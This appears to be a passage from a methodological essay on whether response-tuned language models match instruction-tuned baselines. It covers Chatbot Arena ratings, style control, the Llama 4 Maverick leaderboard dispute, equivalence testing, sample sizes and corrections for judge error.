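A win rate of 43% puts the model about 49 points behind its opponent (400 × log₁₀(0.43 / 0.57) ≈ −49). For comparison, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site, lists text chat ratings for 16 to 22 November 2026.

| Model and opponent | Win rate | Points behind |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth place against first, November 2026 | 46% | 26 |
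| 30th place against first, November 2026 | 44% | 45 |
| Response-tuned Llama-2-7B against its matched baseline | 43.3% | 47 |
| Response-tuned Gemma-2-2B models against their matched baselines | 37.6% | 88 |
| Base Llama-2-7B against the same baseline as the response-tuned one | 2.4% | 644 |

(The first two win rates follow from the ratings. The others come from automatic judges, so the public might have voted differently.)

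By this measure, the response-tuned Llama was about as far behind its baseline as the 30th model was behind the leader. One could call that gap small because the 30th model is very good, or large because developers compete over far fewer points, and the scale doesn't show which is right.

A 47-point gap would at least be easy to detect. In a direct contest between two similar models, the standard error is about 350 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, so the gap would reach two standard errors after about 220 votes.

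### A base model on the leaderboard

The first leaderboard, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), included Meta's LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning, and Alpaca-13B, which Stanford made by tuning LLaMA on instructions and responses. Seven weeks later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed both again.

| Date | LLaMA-13B | Alpaca-13B | Implied win rate for LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
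| 3 May 2023 | 932 | 1008 | 39% |
| 22 June 2023 | 826 | 930 | 35% |

LLaMA was eighth of nine on the first list, ahead of one tuned model, StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B. It was last on the second.

A win rate of 35% is surprisingly high for a base model, given that Llama-2-7B won only 2.4% of comparisons in the Stanford study. Several differences could have contributed. Elo ratings start equal and move apart gradually, and the first list used only about 4,700 votes for all nine models. If two bad answers counted as a tie, LLaMA would have received half a win whenever both it and Alpaca answered badly. A chat-style prompt could also have made LLaMA more helpful, as URIAL did for later base models.

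A rating gap that looks modest can separate an instruction-tuned model from one with no tuning at all. If a response-tuned model came within 100 points of its baseline on a leaderboard like this one, that would be weak evidence that it was as helpful.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the 129 models that took part in Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, with their dates. LLaMA-13B, which had left by August 2023, appears to be the only untuned model among them. None of the names suggests response tuning, and both response-tuning studies came out after the list ends. Neither study reports entering its models. A later entry is possible, since Arena (2025) counted more than 400 models by April 2025, including image models, and companies can test unreleased models there under codenames.

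### Who votes, and on what

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena. Chiang and colleagues sorted the voters' prompts into 600 topics, and the largest topic contained only 1% of them. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single answer from each model. About 23% of conversations were in languages other than English, which could be a harder test for a model tuned on LIMA's thousand mostly English responses.

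The rating gap between two models depends a good deal on the mix of prompts. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating gaps of almost 600 points and about 20 points. If most people asked for film recommendations, the two models would look nearly equal.

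Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. They may write harder prompts than the average user, or prompts meant to make a model fail. Such prompts would help expose a response-tuned model's weaknesses, but the resulting win rate might not apply to a travel agency's customers.

To check the votes, the researchers asked graduate students to judge a sample of the same answers and look up the facts, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The students agreed with the public 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the difference between these rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, as the crowd workers did in the studies of confident answers.

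| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, public | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, two students |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

The public preferred the same model as the students, but the public's gaps in rating points were only 55% to 77% as large. If public voting shrank a response-tuned model's gap by the same proportion, a true deficit of 50 points would appear as roughly 30 to 40.

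### Style control

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a correction for writing style to the ratings. They put extra terms into the Bradley-Terry regression, one for length and three for markdown: the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. With only the length term written out, the equation is:

log-odds that A wins = a − b + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

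The number γ measures how strongly length affects votes across the whole site. Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes 20 extra tokens matter more when the answers are short. Comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives a ratio of 0.33, while comparing 520 tokens with 500 gives 0.02. The strengths a and b estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

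In the new order, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama-3.1-405B climbed to third. Length had a far larger effect than the markdown terms. This contrasts with the strong preference for markdown that Soumik found in several automatic judges, although the site's voters were comparing answers that also differed in content.

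Style control would be useful for comparing a response-tuned model with its matched baseline because it can correct for one model's habit of writing lists in the wrong places, while AlpacaEval corrects only for length. But Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. Like AlpacaEval's length correction, style control may remove some real quality when longer answers are also better. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added controls for emoji and emotional tone.

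### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025. In its announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had a rating of 1417 on LMArena. That put it in second place. It fell to fifth with style control switched on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

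The version that people could download was a different model. In a statement of 8 April that Willison also quoted, LMArena wrote that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected developers to, and should have been more open about having customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 battles for the public to inspect, promised to add the downloadable version and changed its rules.

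Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version was in 32nd place on the leaderboard by 11 April. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a statement that AI News reprinted, that the experimental model was "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

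Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so competes with LMArena, gives an example of the experimental model's style. When asked what time it was, the model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emoji, without answering the question.

Style control narrowed the 30-place gap between the two versions by only three places. The rest must have come from something other than the length and markdown terms, such as tone, content or effects that the regression didn't capture. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many capability tests, roughly midway between the two versions' Arena positions.

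Both versions were Meta chat models with the same name, so a researcher comparing a response-tuned Maverick with "Meta's chat version" could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one they used. Much of a released baseline's lead may come from training for votes, which a response-tuned model has not had.

### Private tests and published scores

The dispute widened three weeks later with *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2 million battles by a team from the company Cohere and several universities. The study found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants on the site before launching Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 models between January and March 2025. Developers could publish only the rating of the variant they chose to release.

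Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are identical, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing many variants raised the best score much more, though the paper reports the increase inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

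LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the two identical models' margins of error overlapped. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

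The operators' estimate is plausible for variants that are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 random scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, a gain of about 14 points. Chance variation is what makes it advantageous to enter a model twice, so the overlapping margins don't refute the paper.

If the variants really differ, a developer who tests 27 styles and releases the one voters like best will keep a higher rating no matter how many more votes come in. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best models, while Singh and colleagues see it as fitting a model to the site. Who is right depends on whether voters prefer the answers that help them most, and the Maverick episode is a reason to doubt that they do.

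Willison objected that the operators' first reply skipped over the unpublished scores. The operators later offered to mark a released model's rating as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. This addresses the effect of luck on the rating but doesn't reveal how the other variants did.

The paper also criticised how unevenly the site shows different companies' models. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of all the data. Singh and colleagues then trained a model with different shares of such data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena Hard, the automatically judged test mentioned earlier. LMArena objected that this test uses no human votes,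 so it can't show how much a rating on the site would rise.

Another disagreement was mostly about which models to label open. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the paper of counting only 8.8%. But the paper lists fully open models (8.9%) separately from those with only their weights published (29.7%), for a total of 38.6%. The paper acknowledges that Cohere also had a stake in the matter, because its own open models were on the leaderboard.

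### Arena in late 2026

Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, eight months after it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Some of its customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks. According to Arena's *FAQ*, developers still test unreleased models under codenames, and the site publishes a model's score only if the developer releases the model and it meets the site's requirements.

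Votes on text chat barely separate the best models. In the November 2026 ratings, only 26 points separated the top ten models, with margins of error between 3 and 10 points. Votes on more demanding tasks can separate the same models more clearly. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh for text, 24 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, but led it by 55 points for building web pages, although the two lists used different settings of Fable 5.2.

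Critics doubt what the text ratings measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. Surge AI, a competitor with an interest in the result, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Chiang and colleagues found much higher agreement between votes and experts.

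Chen, Zheng and Zhu's study of 1.26 million votes gives more reason to trust comparisons between models. For pairs of models that never changed, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat through 2024. But the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month over the whole period. Individual voters became harder to please, and newcomers were stricter from their first vote. The researchers think people's standards rose as they got used to better models.

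This drift limits the use of "both are bad" votes as a public version of the Korean study's "not acceptable" label. A response-tuned model's share from one year couldn't be compared with its baseline's share from another. The researchers found that they could remove most of the drift by comparing each model with unchanged models judged in the same month.

### Putting a response-tuned model to the vote

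If someone entered a response-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and its matched baseline in Chatbot Arena today, the models would get prompts that no researcher chose, from many more people than the three undergraduates in the Korean study. Voters would quickly notice when a model answered the wrong request, and a large gap between the two models' scores would be good evidence that they are not equally helpful.

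A small gap would be harder to interpret, because the rating would depend on which other models were in the Arena. Suppose the response-tuned model fails completely on 13.4% of prompts, always loses when it does, and otherwise matches its baseline. The table shows how far its rating would fall below the baseline's if both models faced only one kind of opponent.

| Opponent | Baseline's win rate | Response-tuned model's win rate | Points behind baseline |
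|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | 90% | 77.9% | 162 |
| Equal to the baseline | 50% | 43.3% | 47 |
| Much stronger | 10% | 8.7% | 28 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap would be the same in every row. It isn't here, because a chat model that occasionally fails completely loses many wins against weak opponents but few against strong ones, which would usually have beaten it anyway.

On the current site, nearly all the opponents would be much stronger. Each model would then need about 3,800 votes for a 28-point gap to reach two standard errors, compared with about 220 if the two were matched directly. A small research model might never collect 3,800 votes, because the site shows the best models more often. Singh and colleagues also found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models, most of them open.

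A private vote would be more informative than joining the leaderboard. Researchers could invite people to bring their own prompts and show them answers from only the response-tuned model and its baseline, in random order and without names. The rating code, including style control, is freely available in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. A few thousand votes would measure the public's preference between the two models to within about two percentage points, and the researchers could keep the answers and check them for factual errors afterwards.

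## Holding the results to a test of equivalence

To establish that two models are equally helpful, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. A vote isn't enough on its own, even if it measures the public's preference to within two percentage points. Neither response-tuning study sets a margin for equivalence, but their published figures are detailed enough to test a few.

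### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two models are equal and checks whether the data would be surprising if they were. The less data researchers collect, the less likely they are to get a surprising result, and the more likely they are to report "no difference". Suppose a response-tuned model wins 22 of 50 comparisons with its baseline, a win rate of 44%. The standard error is 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 58%. The researchers could correctly report no significant difference, even though the model's true win rate might be as low as 30%. With 805 prompts, the same 44% would be clearly significant.

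Researchers often claim that there is no difference without testing for equivalence. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original. In all 16 cases, the researchers had not stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

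### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least a chosen margin, and the data have to rule that out. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests or TOST, has three steps for a win rate:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin Δ. With Δ = 5 points, any true win rate between 45% and 55% counts as equal.
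2. Measure the win rate and its standard error, SE.
3. Test the two ends of the range separately, each at the 5% level:

(win rate − (50% − Δ)) / SE ≥ 1.645

((50% + Δ) − win rate) / SE ≥ 1.645

The models pass only if both conditions hold. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval (the win rate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) to lie inside the range.

A non-inferiority test uses only the first condition. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes it for two models tested on the same data, where the new one may be cheaper or simpler and only has to be not much worse than the old one. This is the better test for someone who wants to replace a chat model, since a more helpful replacement would also be acceptable.

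The human votes on Mistral-7B with the URIAL prompt show how non-inferiority and equivalence tests can give different results. The prompted model's win rate was about 56% on 100 prompts, with a 90% interval of roughly 51% to 60% if each prompt received one verdict. With a margin of 5 points, the model easily passes the non-inferiority test and fails the equivalence test only because it may be more than 5 points better.

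### The Stanford result

If the 43.3% for the response-tuned Llama-2-7B came from 805 yes-or-no verdicts, its standard error would be

√(0.433 × 0.567 / 805) = 1.75 points

and its 90% interval would be 40.4% to 46.2%. The interval excludes 50%, as does the wider 95% interval, so the models differ. At a margin of 10 points, the two test values are 1.9 and 9.5, both above 1.645, and the models are equivalent. At 5 points, the first value is −1.0, so they are not.

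Two models can be both different and equivalent if the difference between them is real but smaller than the margin. Lakens lists this as one of the four possible outcomes of running both tests. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports the same outcome for four models. Their scores in the two languages differed significantly, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the benchmark's margin of 10.

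The Stanford model passes at 10 points only narrowly, and some closely related results fail. The table applies the same calculation to them.

| Response-tuned model | Win rate | 90% interval | Equivalent at 10 points | Equivalent at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.3% | 40.4% to 46.2% | Yes | No |
| Llama-2-7B, markers renamed A and B | 41.8% | 38.9% to 44.7% | No | No |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 43.7% | 40.8% to 46.6% | Yes | No |
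| Gemma-2-9B, average of three datasets | 40.0% | 37.2% to 42.8% | No | No |
| Gemma-2-2B, average of three datasets | 37.6% | 34.8% to 40.4% | No | No |

(The Gemma intervals treat each average as a single comparison on 805 prompts, which probably makes them somewhat too wide.)

Renaming the markers lowered the win rate by 1.5 points, which was enough to change the test's result. The Gemma models from the Korean study would need higher win rates to pass at 10 points, no matter how many prompts the researchers used. Equivalence within 10 points therefore holds for the main Stanford models but not for response tuning in general.

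### What the standard error leaves out

AlpacaEval's scores are fractions, which vary less than yes-or-no verdicts with the same average. If their standard deviation were 0.4 instead of almost 0.5, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the interval 41.0% to 45.6%. The model would still fail the equivalence test with a 5-point margin, because its score of 43.3% is below the 45% limit. If the standard deviation were below about 0.29, the whole interval would fall below 45%, showing that the model is worse by more than 5 points.

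The length correction also changes the error. The best way to estimate that error would be to repeat the regression on many random samples of the prompts and see how much the result varies.

Hewitt and colleagues published a standard deviation of 1.1 points across five training runs. Dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of about 0.5 points for the average, but this can't replace the 1.75 points because it doesn't measure variation across prompts.

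It would also be wrong to treat the 4,025 verdicts from five runs of 805 prompts as independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this pseudoreplication and gives the example of a million data packets from a single simulation run. Five answers to a request for a pancake recipe are little evidence of how the models handle other requests. Treating all the verdicts as independent would cut the standard error to 0.8 points and make the result look far more certain than it is.

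The same problem affects requirement checklists. Llama-3.1-8B's two tuned versions differ by 8 points on InFoBench. The 90% interval for that gap would be about 5.9 to 10.1 points if all the requirements were independent, and roughly 5.2 to 10.8 with a modest correlation of 0.2 between requirements of the same prompt. In either case, the models are not equivalent within a 5-point margin, and the gap is probably larger than that.

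### How many prompts a fair test needs

Two models that really are equal can fail an equivalence test because the study is too small. Lakens gives a formula for the number of observations needed, which for a win rate becomes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / Δ²

Here 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no verdict when both models are equally likely to win, and 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing the test. The table's last column shows how many prompts the test would need if the response-tuned model were very slightly worse.

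| Margin | Prompts needed if the true win rate is 50% | Prompts needed if it is 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 210 | 250 |
| 5 points | 860 | 1,700 |
| 3 points | 2,400 | 15,400 |
| 2 points | 5,400 | No number is enough |

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are nearly enough for a margin of 5 points, where two equal models would pass the equivalence test about 77% of the time. With a margin of 3 points, they would pass only about 5% of the time, because the measured win rate would have to be within 0.1 points of 50%. Failing the test at 3 points would therefore be no evidence against equality. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends checking, before running an evaluation, whether it has enough questions to test the hypothesis.

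The main obstacle is getting about 1,600 new prompts, since more verdicts on the old ones wouldn't be enough. Money is a smaller obstacle. At the prices in AlpacaEval's documentation, 2,400 human comparisons would cost about $700.

Ties reduce the number of prompts needed because they make the win rate vary less. In the URIAL vote, where 71% of verdicts were ties, about 250 prompts would be enough for a margin of 5 points. This is also a weakness, because a study could pass the equivalence test by using easy prompts, which produce more ties.

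One safeguard is to run the same test on a model that ought to fail. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used such a control when comparing designs for part of a language model. All ten pairs of similar designs passed at the chosen margin, but a different design that was only slightly better did not. In the Stanford experiment, the Llama model tuned only on mathematics problems can serve as the control. Its win rate of 23.7% falls far outside a 10-point margin, so AlpacaEval's prompts are at least hard enough to separate that model from a general one.

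For tests with right answers, the number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree about individual questions. On MMLU, Singh found that a compressed model and its original typically disagreed on 14% of questions, and calculated that testing for equivalence within 2 points would take 2,164 questions. That was meant to give an 80% chance of passing, but it gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance, so both pass only about 60% of the time. Lakens's formula gives about 3,000 questions for an 80% chance of passing both. Singh also found that in 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had the same score, they got different questions right, so equal scores don't mean that users would get the same answers.

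### Choosing a margin

The Stanford result passes with a margin of 10 points and fails with 5, so the margin needs to be justified independently of the result. Medical researchers can sometimes base a margin on what patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients start to say they feel slightly better at a difference of 9 millimetres. A similar study of chat models could measure how large a gap people notice in everyday use.

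The margin can also be chosen by how many extra failures it allows. If two models differ only in how often they give useless answers, a 5-point margin on the win rate allows 10 more failures per 100 prompts, and a 10-point margin allows 20. Few developers would accept that many extra failures in a replacement for their chat model. They would want a margin of 2 or 3 points, or a separate limit on failures. Someone studying where the ability to follow instructions comes from could reasonably accept a 10-point margin, because the untuned model is almost 48 points below an even split.

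Margins in percentage points need care on other measures too. When the Llama models were trained on Alpaca, raters rejected 1% of the instruction-tuned model's answers and 2% of the response-tuned model's. These two models would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points of acceptability, but given enough prompts, so would a model that failed five times as often as the baseline. With Dolly, the rejection rates were 3% and 13%, which fail the test with a margin of either 5 or 10 points.

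Published margins vary. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points and also reports results for 3 and 7, so readers can see how much the results depend on the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and notes that a common rule of half a standard deviation would have allowed 0.44. The gap of 0.26 between the response-tuned and instruction-tuned Llama on JustEval's helpfulness scale already exceeds the stricter of those two limits.

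Rules based on standard deviations work badly for win rates. A yes-or-no verdict has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so 0.2 standard deviations is 10 points and half a standard deviation is 25. With a margin of 25 points, even the OLMo model tuned only on mathematics problems, which has a win rate of 30.3%, would count as equivalent to a general chat model.

When researchers have no better basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference their study has enough data to detect. This at least makes the margin explicit, but it gives small studies wide margins, such as 21 points for a study with 50 prompts.

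A reader who distrusts all these choices can instead calculate the smallest margin at which the models would pass. That margin is 9.6 points for the response-tuned Llama-2-7B and 9.2 for OLMo. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the same approach in a study of whether models can report changes to their own computation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns against calling such a result equivalence, because the margin comes from the data. The result only rules out larger differences, which for Llama means a shortfall of more than about 9.6 points in the judge's preferences.

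### Adding the judge's mistakes

People's preferences may differ from the judge's, and the intervals so far ignore this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction for judges that mark answers right or wrong, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the same kind of error affects win rates. For a response-tuned model and its baseline, it becomes

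corrected win rate = (measured win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is how often the judge picks the response-tuned model's answer when people prefer that answer, and q₀ is how often it picks the baseline's answer when people prefer that one. To estimate them, researchers need people to judge some of the same comparisons.

AlpacaEval's original judge matched the majority of human raters about 70% of the time. The table shows what a measured win rate of 43.3% would mean for three judges, each of which is right 70% of the time on average over the two cases.

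| Judge is right when people prefer the response-tuned answer (q₁) | Judge is right when people prefer the baseline's answer (q₀) | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 33% |
| 80% | 60% | 8% |
| 60% | 80% | 58% |

The last two rows show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough, although they are extreme cases and matched models should share many of the features that sway a judge. If one model writes more numbered lists than the other, a judge biased toward such lists could make one kind of mistake more often than the other kind.

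Estimating the judge's accuracy adds uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues' standard error has one term for the prompts and one for each of the two accuracies:

SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the measured win rate, θ is the corrected one, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-checked comparisons of each kind. With 100 checked comparisons of each kind, the 90% interval for the first row of the table would be about 17% to 49%. Without the correction, it was less than 6 points wide. Even if the judge's accuracy were known exactly, the interval would be about 26% to 40%, because dividing by 0.4 also magnifies the uncertainty from the prompts.

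A margin on the judge's win rate also differs from a margin on people's preferences. With this judge, a 10-point difference in the measured win rate corresponds to a 25-point difference in the true one.

In a real example from Fiedler, the accuracies of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of mathematics questions differed by 0.3 points, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. On biology questions, the same judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the judge separately for each model, and warns that close comparisons remain fragile even when the judge's accuracy looks similar for both.

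A non-inferiority test can also check whether a model judge can stand in for human raters. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, replaced one human rating per item with a model's and checked whether the raters' disagreement rose by more than about 10%. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt. The outcome depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough to run the test, so a study of response tuning could run it before trusting its judge.

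### The cases side by side

The table collects the main comparisons. Where two scores appear, the first belongs to the model under test.

| Model under test | Compared with | Prompts | Judge | Turns | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-tuned Llama-2-7B | Matched baseline | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 43.3% win rate | Somewhat less preferred, by under 10 points |
| Response-tuned Gemma-2-9B | Matched baseline | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 40.0% win rate | Less preferred, by about 10 points |
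| Response-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (Alpaca) | Matched baseline | 805 | Three students | 1 | 97% and 99% acceptable | Usable answers almost equally often |
| The same model | Matched baseline | 500 | Automatic, with checklists | 1 | 69% and 77% of requirements | Misses more details |
| Mistral-7B with URIAL | Released baseline | 800 | GPT-4 | 1 | Helpfulness 4.57 and 4.36 | No shortfall on single requests |
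| The same model | Released baseline | 100 | People | 1 | 56% win rate, 71% ties | Not less preferred on these prompts |
| Llama-3.1-8B with URIAL | Released baseline | 80 | GPT-4 | 2 | 6.13 and 8.00 out of 10 | Less helpful, especially in follow-ups |
| Llama-3-8B trained on article continuations | Released baseline | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 33.3% and 20.6% against GPT-4 | Preferred by this judge |
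| The same model | Released baseline | 541 | Computer program | 1 | 36.0% and 76.1% on IFEval | Much worse at precise instructions |
| LLaMA tuned to imitate ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 255 | Crowd workers | 1 | As good or better on about 70% | Similar in style, not in accuracy |
| Untuned LLaMA-13B | Alpaca-13B | Voters' own | The public | 1 or more | 35% implied win rate | Less helpful, by an uncertain amount |

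(The imitation models, which had ordinary instruction tuning, show how much a human vote can miss.)

The results closest to equality all come from tests that used single requests and judges who gave an overall verdict. None of these studies compared a response-tuned model with a released chat model in its final tests, and none tested a response-tuned model in a conversation.

### How much of the gap response tuning closes

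Another way to summarise the evidence is to calculate how far response tuning moves a model from its untuned state towards its instruction-tuned baseline:

share of gap = (response-tuned − untuned) / (instruction-tuned − untuned)

An and colleagues published the necessary scores for several instruments. These are for Llama-3.1-8B with Alpaca.

| Measure | Untuned | Response-tuned | Instruction-tuned | Share of gap |
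|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 5% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Excellent answers | 5% | 91% | 97% | 93% |
| JustEval helpfulness (1 to 5) | 2.01 | 4.22 | 4.48 | 89% |
| InFoBench requirements | 36% | 69% | 77% | 80% |

The same people rated the same answers for the first two rows. Raising the standard from acceptable to excellent lowers the share by about five points, because an answer with a small fault can be acceptable without being excellent. InFoBench records small faults separately, and its prompts contain more requirements that an answer can miss. A measure that misses the remaining differences between the two tuned models will make response tuning look nearly as helpful as instruction tuning.

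Llama with Alpaca is also a favourable case. Across all twelve matched pairs, the share ranges from 85% to 100% for acceptability and from 61% to 91% for helpfulness. The lowest figure is for Gemma-2-9B with Dolly, where the helpfulness scores were 2.55 untuned, 3.38 response-tuned and 3.90 instruction-tuned. Gemma's share is low partly because its untuned score was fairly high and its instruction-tuned score fairly low, which leaves a smaller gap between them.

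How much of the gap closed depends on the scale used to measure it. In the Stanford experiment, the win rate rose from 2.4% for the untuned Llama to 43.3%, and a model equal to the baseline would score 50%. In percentage points, that closes 86% of the gap. On the rating scale used for chess and Chatbot Arena, the same results reduce the deficit from 644 points to 47, which closes 93% of the gap.

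The share is sometimes meaningless. On the six capability tests, it is 160% for the same Llama models, but only because response tuning lowered the average score more than instruction tuning did.

A share also depends on how badly the untuned model does, which has nothing to do with how the two tuned models compare. If a better prompt had raised the untuned Llama's helpfulness score from 2.01 to 3.5, the share would have fallen from 89% to 73%, with no change in either tuned model. And even when the share is high, users might still notice a difference, such as the fourfold rise in rejected answers with Dolly.
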